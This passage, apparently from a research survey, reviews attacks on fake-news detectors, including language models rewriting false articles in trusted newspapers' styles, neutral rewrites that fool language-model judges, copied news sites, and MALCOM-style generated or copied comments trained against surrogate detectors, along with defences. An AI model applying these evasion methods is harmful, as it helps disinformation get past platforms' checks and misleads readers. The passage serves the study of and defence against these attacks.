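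They report the F1 score, which for each label combines precision $P$ (the share of articles given that label that deserve it) and recall $R$ (the share of articles deserving it that get it):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

All scores here are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "real" and "false". A detector based on RoBERTa, another small language model, lost 11 points on PolitiFact, 3 on GossipCop and 30 on LUN. The largest loss was 38 points, for LLaMA2-13B used as a detector without training for the task. GPT-3.5 fell from 69.6 to 42.1 on PolitiFact articles that it had disguised itself.

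Only half of this test, rewriting false articles in CNN's style, matches what a false-news publisher would do. That is a promotion attack. Rewriting a true article as a tabloid story would be a demotion attack, which publishers rarely have reason to make on their own articles, so that half is more useful for checking how detectors treat honest reporting in a sensational style. Because the loss combines both halves, it doesn't show how many more false articles evaded detection.

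It is also unclear how well the rewrites preserved the original articles' claims. Wu and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to check whether an article supported the main claim of its rewrite, and whether the rewrite supported the main claim of the article. The result was yes in 86% to 89% of cases. But they checked neutral-sounding rewrites of the kind they used for training, not the CNN and *Enquirer* versions, and GPT-3.5 had also produced the rewrites. In the example they printed, the rewrite added "allegedly" to a flat statement about what some photographs showed. Like the hedged claims in the previous section, a change like this can make a false statement harder to call false.

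### Training a detector to ignore style

Wu and colleagues built a defence called SheepDog. For each training article, GPT-3.5 writes one version in a sober tone and one in a sensational or emotional tone. SheepDog then learns from three penalties at once:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{news}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{style}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{attr}}$$

The first is the usual penalty for mislabeling the original article. The second grows when the predictions for the two rewrites differ from the prediction for the original. The third trains SheepDog to predict why an article is false, for example because it lacks credible sources. GPT-3.5 supplied these reasons for the training set.

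The table gives F1 scores for RoBERTa and for SheepDog, which is built on it.

| Dataset | RoBERTa, unaltered text | RoBERTa, attacked | SheepDog, unaltered text | SheepDog, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolitiFact | 87.4 | 76.2 | 88.4 | 81.0 |
| GossipCop | 74.1 | 71.0 | 75.8 | 74.5 |
| LUN | 82.1 | 52.5 | 93.0 | 85.6 |

Nearly all the improvement comes from the rewrites. SheepDog scored 53.3 on the attacked LUN articles without the rewrites, about the same as plain RoBERTa, but still scored 84.8 without the reasons.

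LUN accounts for most of the gain, even on unaltered text. Wu and colleagues say this is because the publishers in LUN's test set do not appear in its training set, so a detector that has memorised publishers' styles fails on new ones. But they also describe their split of LUN as random, which would normally put the same publishers in both sets, so the explanation needs checking.

SheepDog trains on a fixed set of four tones. In *Adversarial Style Augmentation via Large Language Model for Robust Fake News Detection*, Park, Han and colleagues (2024) argue that a detector may simply memorise such a set. Their method, AdStyle, looks for new styles that the detector currently handles badly. In each of ten rounds, GPT-3.5 sees earlier rewriting instructions with their scores and proposes 30 more. AdStyle tries each on 30 training articles and scores it by

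$$s = |0.5 - \text{AUC}|$$

AUC is the chance that the detector rates a random false article as more suspicious than a random real one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and a low $s$ means the detector is close to that. AdStyle avoids instructions that push the AUC far below 0.5, because a rewrite that reverses the detector's verdicts has probably damaged the content. It keeps three instructions that push the detector toward guessing, preserve the meaning and differ from one another. It then trains the detector on articles rewritten with them, a form of adversarial training that changes whole styles instead of single words.

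The instructions soon specified macabre or apocalyptic tones that no serious newspaper uses. Training the detector on the resulting text still helped against imitations of ordinary newspapers. Park and colleagues think the unusual sentences helped by exposing the detector to new structures.

They tested the detectors on articles rewritten in the styles of CNN, the *New York Times*, the *Sun* and the *National Enquirer*. The table gives the average AUC across the four styles. Constraint is a collection of social media posts about COVID-19.

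| Dataset | Ordinary detector, unaltered text | Ordinary detector, attacked | SheepDog, attacked | AdStyle, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolitiFact | 0.936 | 0.855 | 0.901 | 0.940 |
| GossipCop | 0.865 | 0.845 | 0.867 | 0.872 |
| Constraint | 0.989 | 0.874 | 0.963 | 0.972 |

AdStyle outperforms SheepDog slightly with full training data and by more when data is scarce. With a tenth of the PolitiFact training set, AdStyle scored 0.783 under attack and SheepDog scored 0.653. AdStyle also stayed ahead when Google's Gemini-Pro restyled the articles, which suggests that it had not just learned patterns specific to GPT-3.5.

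These losses look milder than those in Wu and colleagues' test, partly because the attacks differ. Park and colleagues appear to give every article in a test the same publisher's style, which removes style as a clue, whereas Wu and colleagues made style point to the wrong answer. AUC also measures only how well a detector ranks articles, so a platform that keeps its old threshold could do worse than the AUC suggests. Park and colleagues tested an attacker who tells the language model to evade detection, and AdStyle scored 0.946. They don't report results for an adaptive attacker who runs AdStyle's own search for difficult styles against the finished detector.

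Both defences train for style invariance. If $r$ is any rewrite that changes only style, the detector should satisfy

$$f(r(x)) = f(x)$$

A detector that calls every article real also satisfies this equation. Invariance stops a detector from basing its verdict on style, but the detector still needs a good basis among the remaining features, such as topics, names and claims that resemble those in the training set. For the reasons given in the previous section, a style-invariant detector may not distinguish a true report from a copy with an altered casualty figure. This training therefore helps against disguise but gives no protection against a new falsehood in a plausible story.

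### Neutral tone and language-model judges

A publisher may be able to mislead a detector by changing an article's sentiment, without imitating a particular newspaper. Tahmasebi, Müller-Budack and Ewerth (2026), in *Robust Fake News Detection using Large Language Models under Adversarial Sentiment Attacks*, used a language model to rewrite articles in a positive, negative or neutral tone without changing their facts. When the model made real articles negative and false ones positive, RoBERTa's F1 on PolitiFact fell from 81.3 to 59.8, and SheepDog's fell from 89.9 to 78.4.

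When LLaMA-3.1-8B acted as an untrained judge, neutral rewriting made more false articles pass as real than rewriting with either emotion. Before rewriting, the model caught only 22 of the 45 false articles in the PolitiFact test set. After neutral rewriting, 10 of those 22 passed as real, an attack success rate of 45%. The model also caught four rewritten articles that it had missed in their original form, so the total caught fell to 16. On GossipCop, 128 of the 267 false articles it had originally caught passed after neutral rewriting, or 48%.

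In AdSent, a defence by Tahmasebi and colleagues, a language model rewrites the training articles in a neutral tone, and a LLaMA model learns to classify the rewritten versions. AdSent rewrites new articles in the same way before classifying them.

They report results for real and false articles separately, which shows which kind of error an attack causes. The table covers the 45 real and 45 false PolitiFact articles. "Publisher styles" refers to Wu and colleagues' attacks, which put real news in the style of a tabloid and false news in the style of CNN or the *New York Times*. The ranges cover four versions of the attack.

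| Detector | Text | Real articles judged real | False articles caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| SheepDog | Unaltered | 91% | 88% |
| SheepDog | Publisher styles | 80–82% | 78–85% |
| SheepDog | Neutral | 69% | 98% |
| AdSent | Unaltered | 96% | 84% |
| AdSent | Publisher styles | 78–82% | 91–93% |
| AdSent | Neutral | 91% | 84% |
| LLaMA-3.1, untrained | Unaltered | 100% | 49% |
| LLaMA-3.1, untrained | Neutral | 89% | 36% |

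Imitating CNN or the *New York Times* got somewhat more false articles past SheepDog but fewer past AdSent. Most of the drop in the combined score came from real articles in tabloid style. The test set is small, but these figures suggest that a false-news publisher gains less from a style attack on a well-trained detector than that drop implies.

They also limit Tahmasebi and colleagues' conclusion that detectors take neutral text for real. That holds for the untrained LLaMA model, but SheepDog tended to take neutral text for fake. On GossipCop, it classified only 7% of neutral real articles as real. It may have detected traces of machine rewriting and treated them as signs of falsehood, but the experiment doesn't test this.

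The evidence that the neutral rewrites kept their facts is limited. One expert compared 10 of them with the originals and found no changed facts. Only 70% of the negative rewrites kept their facts, and most of the errors were quotations that the language model had altered.

Singh and colleagues found neutral rewriting much less harmful when they tested three untrained models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on the same three collections. Neutral and objective rewrites barely changed the results, and accuracy on GossipCop rose slightly. Sensational and emotional rewrites cut accuracy to between 58% and 83% of its original value.

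The two studies used different models and different articles, so they don't directly contradict each other. Singh and colleagues also do not separate real from false articles. If a neutral tone makes a model more likely to judge any article real, it will be right about more real articles and wrong about more false ones, and overall accuracy may hardly change. This can't be the whole explanation, because overall accuracy fell from 74% to 62% on PolitiFact in Tahmasebi and colleagues' test. For now, neutral rewriting is a plausible promotion attack on an untrained judge, but its success rate is uncertain.

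Singh and colleagues were mainly interested in whether a model's confidence gives warning of an attack. They sorted verdicts into groups $B_m$ of similar confidence and measured the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by group size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

LLaMA-3-8B classified 87% of unaltered LUN articles correctly, with a calibration error of 0.016. Under the publisher-style attacks, its average accuracy fell to about 49% and its calibration error rose to about 0.335, because it remained roughly 80% confident in its verdicts. The most damaging version reduced accuracy to 37%, so at least half of all the test articles must have gone from a right verdict to a wrong one.

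A platform that sends only uncertain verdicts to human reviewers would miss many of these errors. This approach works better against word substitution, which often stops near the threshold, than against style attacks, which have no such stopping point. Singh and colleagues caution that sensational rewrites may confuse these models on any task, and they did not run the control experiment that would settle the question.

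### Real news in the wrong style

A detector that relies on style can flag honest reporting without any attack. In *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?*, Lai (2026) gave four commercial models 1,421 real celebrity stories and 379 real articles about public affairs, all from GossipCop. GPT-5.2 labeled 20.9% of the celebrity stories and 12.1% of the public-affairs articles as fake. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the rates were 17.5% and 7.4%. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash made few such mistakes and showed no clear difference between the genres.

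Lai then rewrote 50 of the celebrity stories as hard news to test whether their style had caused the models to flag them. DeepSeek flagged 10% both before and after the rewrite, while GPT-5.2's rate rose from 22% to 32%. The models' explanations for the errors often described claims about private lives as unverifiable or dismissed entertainment reporting as a genre. A change of style addresses neither objection, so a publisher cannot count on it to keep a true celebrity story from being flagged.

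The rewriting test is small, and the models' verdicts are unstable. When Lai reran the same prompt on the 249 celebrity stories that DeepSeek had flagged, it labeled 94 of them real. Telling DeepSeek to act as an entertainment-news fact-checker led it to label about half of the rest real, without measurably reducing its ability to catch false stories. A similar instruction helped GPT-5.2 little.

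Detectors can still flag plain prose if a language model wrote it. Su, Zhuo and colleagues (2023), in *Fake News Detectors are Biased against Texts Generated by Large Language Models*, trained detectors on real news written by people and false news written by both people and ChatGPT. A large RoBERTa detector caught 99.9% of the machine-written false articles on GossipCop and 78.0% of the human-written ones. But the detectors did much worse on real news after ChatGPT had paraphrased it. Machine-written text had appeared only among the false examples in training, so the detectors could use it as a sign of falsehood.

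This bias could hurt an honest newsroom that edits with a language model. It could also hurt a false-news publisher, because disguising an article as CNN's may remove one suspicious pattern and add another. Su and colleagues reduced the bias by adding paraphrased real news to the training set. This is fairer to honest publishers, but it also removes a clue that had helped detectors catch disguised false news.

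### New domains and copied websites

Many systems judge the publisher as well as the text. The simplest, such as BS Detector, use a list of unreliable domains. A listed publisher can register a new domain to get past the list until someone adds the new address, but the publisher loses any readers and search ranking the old site had.

Some detectors use features of how a page is built. *A Topic-Agnostic Approach for Identifying Fake News Pages* (Castelo, Almeida and colleagues, 2019) combined language features with the number of advertisements, whether an author was named, and the types of layout code on the page. Its main dataset had 7,136 pages from 79 unreliable sites and 7,104 from 58 reliable ones, and each page had its site's label. The detector therefore learned what pages from reliable sites tend to look like, and someone who copies a reliable site's pages also copies most of those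 features.

The Doppelganger campaign imitated at least 17 media outlets, including *Bild* and the *Guardian*, according to EU DisinfoLab, the Brussels-based research group that exposed it in September 2022. The operators registered web addresses that resembled the real ones, copied the outlets' designs and published pro-Russian articles under their names. In September 2024 the US Justice Department seized 32 domains that it linked to the campaign, which it attributed to Russian companies directed by the Russian government.

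The operators had publisher access to their own pages and could choose the apparent source, but they did not control the newspapers' real domains. A copied site can mislead a detector that uses the outlet's name or layout, but the exact address gives a detector enough information to tell the copy from the original.

There seems to be no published test of a misinformation detector on Doppelganger pages or similar copies, so nobody knows how often they would evade detection. Castelo and colleagues tested ordinary news pages. The nearest evidence concerns only the stated source. Lai cites Germani and Spitale's finding that language models judge a text differently when its attributed source changes. A language model that receives only the text of a copied page, with the newspaper's name at the top, cannot check the page's web address.

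Source reputation can help if the system attaches it to a verified address rather than to the name on the page. The system would have to follow each link to its final destination and compare that domain with a list the outlet has confirmed. A padlock in the browser is not enough, because a copied site can also get a security certificate, which normally shows only that the site controls its own domain. Verification would make copying riskier than starting a new site under a new name, since a page with the *Guardian*'s design at an address the *Guardian* doesn't own is suspicious whatever its text says.

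An address check won't flag a new site that operates under its own name. The system has to treat that site as unknown, as it would an honest local news site that had just opened. A verified address also doesn't guarantee that a story is true, because reputable outlets make mistakes and attackers sometimes break into their sites.

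## Outsiders who can only post comments

An outsider who wants a newspaper's story flagged as misinformation can try to do it by posting comments, since copying the newspaper's website doesn't affect the original story. Le and colleagues built MALCOM to test whether comments are enough.

### What an added comment can change

In comment injection, the article $x$ stays fixed. The attacker chooses a target label $L^*$ and looks for comments $C^{adv}$ such that

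$$f(x,\; C \oplus C^{adv}) = L^*$$

where $\oplus$ means adding to the end of a list. Setting $L^* = 0$ gives a promotion attack and $L^* = 1$ a demotion attack. Tong and colleagues write the combination as a union of sets, which ignores order. Order matters for detectors that read comments in sequence, where the latest comment may count for more than its share.

The attacker can't remove anything, so if 40 people have already called a story a hoax, the detector can still use all 40 comments. But the attacker can target any article with open comments, whoever published it. The attacker can also wait until after publication, see how readers react, and then push the verdict in either direction.

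A commenter also avoids the main difficulty of the rewording attacks, which is keeping the article's message intact. The article doesn't change, so its correct label doesn't either, and nobody has to check whether a successful attack has produced a new claim. The comment doesn't have to bear on whether the story is true. In Le and colleagues' example of demotion, a detector classified a 2018 *Guardian* story correctly until they added a vague remark about somebody having been a conservative a few months earlier.

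The comment must get past moderation, which may remove garbled or irrelevant text. Le and colleagues point out that people tolerate slang and abbreviations in comments that would look odd in an article, so the attacker has some freedom in wording.

A simple model shows how the number of comments trades off against their content. Suppose a detector adds a score for the article, $\alpha(x)$, to the average score of its comments, and answers "false" when the total is above zero. Let $\bar{c}$ be the average score of the honest comments, $\bar{a}$ the average score of the injected ones, and $r$ the attack ratio. After the attack, the total is

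$$s' = \alpha(x) + \frac{\bar{c} + r\,\bar{a}}{1 + r}$$

The injected comments supply 0.4/1.4, or 29%, of the average at an attack ratio of 40%, and half at 100%. To promote a false story, the attacker has to bring $s'$ down to zero, either by adding more comments or by finding comments with lower scores. Adding more has a limited effect because $s'$ never falls below $\alpha(x) + \bar{a}$. If the article's own score is high enough, no number of comments can bring $s'$ to zero.

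One of the detectors that Le and colleagues attacked comes close to this model because it averages its comments. dEFEND does not, because the comments affect how much weight it gives to each part of the article. The article therefore has no fixed score of its own, and the limit doesn't apply.

### How MALCOM learns to write comments

MALCOM's generator is a neural network that takes an article $x$ and some random numbers $z$, and writes a comment $c^*$ one word at a time. The probability of each word depends on the words before it:

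$$p(c^* \mid x, z) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(c^*_t \mid c^*_1, \dots, c^*_{t-1}, x, z)$$

Different values of $z$ give different comments for the same article. Four penalties, all with equal weight, shape what the generator writes.

The generator learns to imitate the general form of a comment by predicting the next word in comments that people wrote under the training articles.

**Style.** A second network, the discriminator $D$, learns to tell generated comments from human ones. The generator's penalty is

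$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{style}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(D(c) - D(c^*)\big)\right]$$

where $c$ is a human comment and $\sigma$ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. With the signs as Le and colleagues print them, $D$ has to be a score for how artificial a comment looks. The penalty shrinks when the generated comment looks less artificial than the human one. The discriminator trains towards the opposite goal, so each network has to keep up with the other.

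**Topic.** The third penalty compares the generated comments with article titles. If $k$ measures the similarity of two texts, and $t$ and $t'$ are titles, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{topic}} = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,k(t, t') + \mathbb{E}\,k(c^*, c^{*\prime}) - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(t, c^*)}$$

The last term lowers the penalty when comments resemble titles. The other two terms account for similarity among titles and among comments. Le and colleagues use titles because they are short and summarise the article, and because earlier research found that social media users rely more on headlines than on articles when they comment and share.

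**Attack.** The last penalty comes from a surrogate detector $f$, which estimates the probability that an article is false. For promotion it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}} = -\log\big(1 - f(x,\, C \oplus \{c^*\})\big)$$

and for demotion it is $-\log f(x,\, C \oplus \{c^*\})$. The penalty is small when the added comment makes the surrogate confident in the label that the attacker wants.

Training adjusts the generator by calculating how a small change in its parameters would change each penalty. This calculation fails when the generator picks a single word, because there is no small step from one word to another. MALCOM therefore uses Gumbel-Softmax, which replaces the single word with a weighted blend of words during training. The surrogate's output then changes smoothly with the generator's parameters, so the generator can learn from it.

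The training runs as follows:

1. The generator learns to imitate human comments.
2. The surrogate learns to detect false news from the same training articles and their comments.
3. The generator trains against the discriminator, then on the topic penalty, then on the attack penalty.
4. Step 3 repeats until the results stop improving.

To attack a new article, MALCOM generates several comments with different values of $z$ and keeps the one that best fits the topic. It doesn't need to query a detector at this stage, whereas the word-substitution attacks on articles used dozens or hundreds of queries per text. But each generator is trained for one target label, so an attacker needs one for promotion and another for demotion.

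### What each penalty contributes

Le and colleagues ran an ablation, in which they removed parts of MALCOM and measured the effect. The table gives their promotion results on GossipCop against the surrogate itself. They score writing quality with BLEU, which measures how many word sequences a comment shares with human comments that the generator has not seen.

| Version | Writing quality | Topic match | Success rate |
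|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.645 | 0.727 | 39% |
| Imitation, style and topic | 0.741 | 0.769 | 43% |
| Imitation and attack | 0.740 | 0.659 | 99% |
| All four penalties | 0.759 | 0.730 | 98% |

The success rate was 42% with no attack, and the two versions without the attack penalty stayed within three points of that. A realistic, on-topic comment therefore has almost no effect by itself, and nearly all of the attack's effect comes from training against the surrogate.

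The style and topic penalties mainly make the comments more presentable. On GossipCop they improved the topic match, while the writing quality hardly changed. On PHEME they raised the quality score from 0.517 to 0.776 and cut the success rate from 100% to 97%. Le and colleagues observed that without the penalties, the generator sacrificed style for success and eventually repeated the same few words. They always removed the two penalties together, so the ablation doesn't show what each contributes.

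The quality and topic scores are rough guides. Genuine comments got a lower BLEU score than MALCOM's (0.650 against 0.759 on GossipCop) because people use a wider vocabulary, so a high score means that a comment is typical rather than well written. The formula printed for topic match is probably a misprint. It is one minus the similarity of the two texts, which would give unrelated texts the higher score, but Le and colleagues treat a high score as a good match.

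### Results against five detectors

The experiment used 4,792 GossipCop articles with 116,308 comments and 5,476 PHEME items with 52,612 comments, all from Twitter. Le and colleagues trained the generator and the detectors on 90% of each dataset and tested the attack on the rest. PHEME has no full articles, so they used titles instead.

The white-box target was a recurrent neural network (RNN), which reads the comments in sequence. The same network served as the surrogate for transfer attacks on five other detectors: another RNN, a convolutional network (CNN) that averages the encoded comments, a related model called textCNN, the text-only version of CSI, and dEFEND.

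Le and colleagues compared MALCOM with four simpler attacks. CopyCat takes a random comment from a similar training article that has the target label. The other three start with CopyCat's comment and alter it:

- HotFlip replaces its most influential word.
- TextBugger changes a word in one of several ways, including misspelling it.
- UniTrigger adds an opening phrase chosen to work on many articles.

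The table gives the success rates for promotion. The transfer columns are averages over the five detectors.

| Attack | GossipCop, white box | GossipCop, transfer | PHEME, white box | PHEME, transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 54% | 53% | 54% |
| CopyCat | 50% | 72% | 78% | 75% |
| HotFlip | 80% | 82% | 96% | 82% |
| TextBugger | 75% | 77% | 98% | 82% |
| UniTrigger | 93% | 77% | 95% | 77% |
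| MALCOM | 98% | 92% | 97% | 86% |

MALCOM transferred best in both collections. UniTrigger did nearly as well against the white-box target but lost much of its advantage on the other detectors, which suggests that its phrases exploited quirks of that network. MALCOM without the style and topic penalties transferred even better on PHEME, at 93%, so an attacker who expected no moderation would do better to leave them out.

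CopyCat chooses comments without using a detector, yet on GossipCop it scored 50% against the white-box RNN and 69% against the other RNN. Two networks of the same general design can evidently differ considerably in how easy they are to fool. Small differences between the white-box and transfer columns are therefore weak evidence of how much an attacker gains from knowing the detector's parameters.

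The evidence for demotion is much thinner. Le and colleagues report white-box success rates of about 92% on GossipCop and 95% on PHEME, but give no rate before the attack and no transfer results. The white-box experiments used only the RNN, yet they state in the abstract that MALCOM forces five detectors to output "fake" 93.5% of the time on average, which is the average of the two white-box figures. Penn State's press release, *Tricking fake news detectors with malicious user comments*, repeats the claim that MALCOM fooled five detectors more than 93% of the time. It is unclear how well demotion works against the other detectors. This gap is important because demotion is the attack for which outsiders most need comments.

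### What the success rates measure

The success rates with no attack run from 42% to 65% across the individual detectors, so they can't cover only false articles that the detector had caught. Three other readings are possible:

- The rate covers every article that the detector had classified correctly, true or false. True articles then count as successes from the start. About 60% of the GossipCop articles and 64% of the PHEME items are true, so a perfect detector would start at those rates.
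- It covers all false articles, including those that the detector had already missed.
- It covers all articles in the test set and gives the share labelled real.

The first of these is closest to the paper's wording, but the published figures aren't enough to determine which is correct. The correction for items that already had the targeted label, $(a - b)/(1 - b)$, works for all three. The next table applies it to MALCOM's transfer results.

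| Detector | GossipCop, before | GossipCop, after | GossipCop, share turned | PHEME, before | PHEME, after | PHEME, share turned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 51% | 96% | 92% | 51% | 89% | 78% |
| CNN | 50% | 94% | 88% | 50% | 89% | 79% |
| CSI, text only | 52% | 91% | 82% | 61% | 89% | 72% |
| textCNN | 55% | 88% | 73% | 54% | 89% | 76% |
| dEFEND | 65% | 91% | 75% | 54% | 76% | 47% |

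On average, MALCOM flipped the labels of 82% of the remaining articles on GossipCop and 70% on PHEME. It is still a strong attack, though weaker than the published rates of around 90% suggest. CopyCat flipped 40% on GossipCop and 45% on PHEME, so on PHEME copied comments were nearly two-thirds as effective as generated ones.

The correction also changes how dEFEND compares with the other detectors. MALCOM's 91% success rate against dEFEND on GossipCop is no lower than its rate against CSI, but dEFEND's rate was higher before the attack, so MALCOM flipped fewer of the remaining articles. On PHEME, it flipped fewer than half of the remaining articles. dEFEND may be harder to mislead with an unrelated comment because it processes the comments together with the article, but the experiment doesn't isolate that feature.

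Tong and colleagues also report promotion and demotion separately for GenFEND, another detector that reads comments. They count only verdicts that were right before the attack, so the success rate starts from zero. Comments written by language models flipped the verdict on 32% to 50% of the false items GenFEND had caught and 36% to 55% of the true items it had accepted, depending on the dataset. The attack had substantial success in both directions, but these rates don't show that MALCOM is stronger, because MALCOM was tested on different datasets.

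### Articles that already have comments

All the MALCOM results above are for articles without existing comments. Le and colleagues call this the most optimistic scenario for the attacker, because there are no honest comments to outweigh. It is unusual in their data, where GossipCop articles average about 24 comments and PHEME items about 10. An attacker can create these conditions by commenting within minutes of publication, when a platform would most like an early verdict, but a detector that waited for ten comments would avoid them.

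Le and colleagues separately tested MALCOM on GossipCop articles with up to 20 existing comments. In the white-box setting, its success rate stayed at 80% or higher with an attack ratio as low as 40%, while UniTrigger needed a ratio of 100%. For comparison, the rate for this detector before the attack was 42% on articles without comments.

A ratio of 40% means two malicious comments on an article with five comments and eight on an article with 20. One account could plausibly post two, but eight would look odd, so the attacker would probably need several accounts. On a story with 1,000 comments, the same ratio would mean 400, unless the detector used only the first few comments.

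When Le and colleagues varied the number of malicious comments, white-box success hardly changed once there was more than one. Transfer success varied more with the ratio of malicious to existing comments. At ratios of 40% or above, MALCOM's transfer success was higher on articles with more existing comments. At a fixed ratio, the attacker also posts more comments on those articles, so the result doesn't necessarily contradict the idea that honest comments protect an article. Nor does it show that a fixed number of malicious comments works better on a busy article.

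Le and colleagues divide the attack into choosing an article, generating comments and posting them, but they studied only how to generate the comments. Their main results therefore assume that every comment reaches the detector, although they also tested the comments against filters and human judges.

### Attackers who share the detector's training data

MALCOM's transfer attacks also assume that the surrogate and the target were trained on the same articles and comments, which makes transfer easier. Suppose comments about a television season happen to appear mostly under true stories in the training data. Both detectors can learn this correlation, so a comment that exploits it in one will probably work on the other. A detector trained on different data might not have learned it.

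CopyCat may benefit even more because it takes its comments from the training set, so the detector was trained on the same text with the label that the attacker wants. Some of its success could come from the detector having memorised those comments. An attacker would lose this advantage against a platform with private training data, unless they happened to copy a comment that the platform had also used.

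Le and colleagues acknowledge the limitation and leave transfer between datasets to later research. They also didn't test whether comments generated from one kind of news, such as politics, work on another, such as health. Their transfer rates show that changing the detector's design alone gives little protection, but the experiments don't measure how much different training data would add.

### Comments copied from real readers

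Le and colleagues used CopyCat as a simple baseline. Koren, Underwood and colleagues developed the same idea into a more selective attack in *Evaluating the Robustness of Fake News Detectors to Adversarial Attacks* (2024), and published a longer version as a journal article in 2025. An earlier abstract, *Adversarial Analysis of Fake News Detectors* (2022), reported preliminary tests on dEFEND alone, in which the attack beat CopyCat in most cases.

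CopyCat picks at random among suitable comments, and many of them may have no effect on the detector. Koren and colleagues first measure what each comment does to the article under which it originally appeared. If $s$ is the detector's confidence that an article $x_0$ is false, then the influence of a comment $c$ is

$$I(c) = s(x_0, \{c\}) - s(x_0, \varnothing)$$

A negative value means the comment makes its own article look less false. For a promotion attack, Koren and colleagues look for comments with negative influence under true articles. For demotion, they look for comments with positive influence under false ones. They can also set a minimum size for the influence to keep only the strongest candidates.

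A comment's effect under one article only imperfectly predicts its effect under another. In the simple model above, each comment's score doesn't depend on the article, so a comment that lowers the total under one article tends to lower it under others. In dEFEND, a comment's effect depends on how it relates to the article, so it may transfer less well.

Koren and colleagues then choose between two kinds of comment. Topic-specific comments resemble the article under attack. Generic comments have little to do with the articles they were first posted under, so they could appear under almost any article. In both cases the attacker selects several candidates but adds only one comment to the target article.

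Koren and colleagues tested dEFEND, textCNN and a RoBERTa-based detector on GossipCop and PolitiFact. They counted an attack as successful only if it changed a correct verdict to a wrong one, so their success rate is zero before any attack. It can't be compared directly with Le and colleagues' rates, which start at around half. The only fair comparison between copied and generated comments is Koren and colleagues' own, which used the same articles, detectors and measure for every attack. In their 2024 abstract, they give no success rates but report that the copied comments matched or outperformed both CopyCat and MALCOM in nearly all cases.

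Part of that advantage may come from the attacker's knowledge and number of attempts. An attacker who measures influence on the target itself chooses which comments to copy using information that MALCOM's transfer attack doesn't use. Having several candidates could also help. If each candidate had an independent 20% chance of working and the attacker could test five on the detector, at least one would work 67% of the time ($1 - 0.8^5 \approx 0.67$), compared with 20% for a method that tried only one.

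Koren and colleagues also used surrogate models to choose comments, so the attacker didn't have to query the target. The results were higher than or comparable to those of CopyCat and MALCOM in nearly all cases. This is the better comparison, since MALCOM also relies on a surrogate. But the attacker again had access to the datasets, so these results share the uncertainty about private training data.

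The attacks worked better on articles with no existing comments. Koren and colleagues had expected this because the detectors are less accurate without comments. These articles also have no genuine comments to offset the added one. Topic-specific comments were particularly effective for promotion.

dEFEND resisted the attacks better than RoBERTa did, although both had an accuracy above 80%. This fits the corrected MALCOM figures, in which dEFEND was among the harder targets. The results for textCNN are less consistent. Koren and colleagues found it easier to fool than the other two and attributed this to its lower accuracy of 69%, but on GossipCop MALCOM turned a smaller share of articles for textCNN than for any other detector. MALCOM had trained against an RNN, so its comments may have suited textCNN badly. A detector can look robust simply because the attacker practised on something else.

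Copied comments are hard to filter because real people wrote them, so they lack the signs of machine writing that a classifier could detect. Koren and colleagues report that synthetic comments can be identified with 99% accuracy, although Le and colleagues' own classifier reached only 68% on MALCOM's comments. *A New Attack Surface*, by Ahmed and Spezzano (2026), instead uses a language model to write natural-looking comments around words that influence the detector.

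A filter that looks only at a comment's text must make the same decision wherever that text appears, so blocking a copied comment also blocks the original reader's comment. A filter that also looks at the article can reject off-topic comments. This could catch some generic comments, but it would also remove honest remarks that wander from the subject, and topic-specific comments would probably pass.

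A platform could search its own record of earlier comments for the same text from a different account. An exact match would be stronger evidence of copying for a long or unusual comment than for a short reaction such as "so sad", which recurs naturally. The attacker could reword the comment to avoid a match, but rewording might change the comment's effect on the detector, and if software did the rewording, a test for machine writing might work again.

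## Defences for detectors that read comments

Before a malicious comment can change a detector's verdict, an account has to post it, the platform has to keep it, and the detector has to give it some weight alongside the honest comments. The platform can intervene at each of these stages or use a detector that doesn't read comments.

### Filtering comments

A filter reduces the attacker's influence only if it removes a larger share of the malicious comments than of the honest ones. If it removes a share $t$ of the malicious comments and a share $u$ of the honest ones, it changes the attack ratio from $r$ to

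$$r' = r\,\frac{1 - t}{1 - u}$$

A filter that removes the attacker's comments and honest comments at the same rate leaves the ratio between them unchanged. If it removes honest comments at a higher rate, the attacker's comments make up a larger share of what the detector reads, which helps the attacker.

Le and colleagues tested MALCOM against a comment filter. The filter removed any comment in which a network trained to recognise misspelt words found more than one suspicious word. It also removed comments that matched the article's topic clearly less well than the article's title did.

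The filter worked well against clumsy attacks. It cut the success rates of HotFlip and TextBugger, which alter words in copied comments, by around two-thirds. MALCOM also did much worse when trained without its style and topic penalties. Le and colleagues print its success rate under the filter as "0.64%", but probably mean 0.64, or 64%, since they give their other rates as fractions. The full version of MALCOM still had the highest success rate of any attack on both datasets.

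The spelling rule also removed about a third of the genuine comments that CopyCat had copied from the training data, but a smaller share of MALCOM's, because genuine comments contain more typos than MALCOM's generated ones. Used alone, the rule would therefore raise the attack ratio. For example, if an article has 20 honest comments and eight malicious ones, the ratio is 40%. Removing a third of the honest comments leaves about 13, and if the rule catches only one malicious comment, the ratio rises above 50%.

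A filter can instead look for traces of a particular attack. Le and colleagues trained a classifier on 91 features of word use to separate MALCOM's comments from human ones, and it was right 68% of the time. They estimate that it would remove about 70% of MALCOM's comments and 30% of the human ones, which would cut an attack ratio of 100% to 43%. In their white-box tests on articles with existing comments, MALCOM succeeded at least 80% of the time at a ratio of 40%, so a success rate of around 80% after filtering looks more like a minimum than the maximum they conclude it would be. The test also favoured the defender, who knew which attack to expect and had examples of it.

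People did little better than the classifier. Le and colleagues showed comments on PHEME items to over 100 paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. The workers correctly identified about 61% of the machine-written comments and 58% of the human ones. When they saw one of each, they picked out the machine-written one 54% of the time. None of these results differed significantly from guessing, but the samples were too small to establish that people can't tell the comments apart. The three tests had only 46, 56 and 120 responses. With 46 responses, workers needed about 62% accuracy to reach significance, so the test would usually have missed a true accuracy of 60%.

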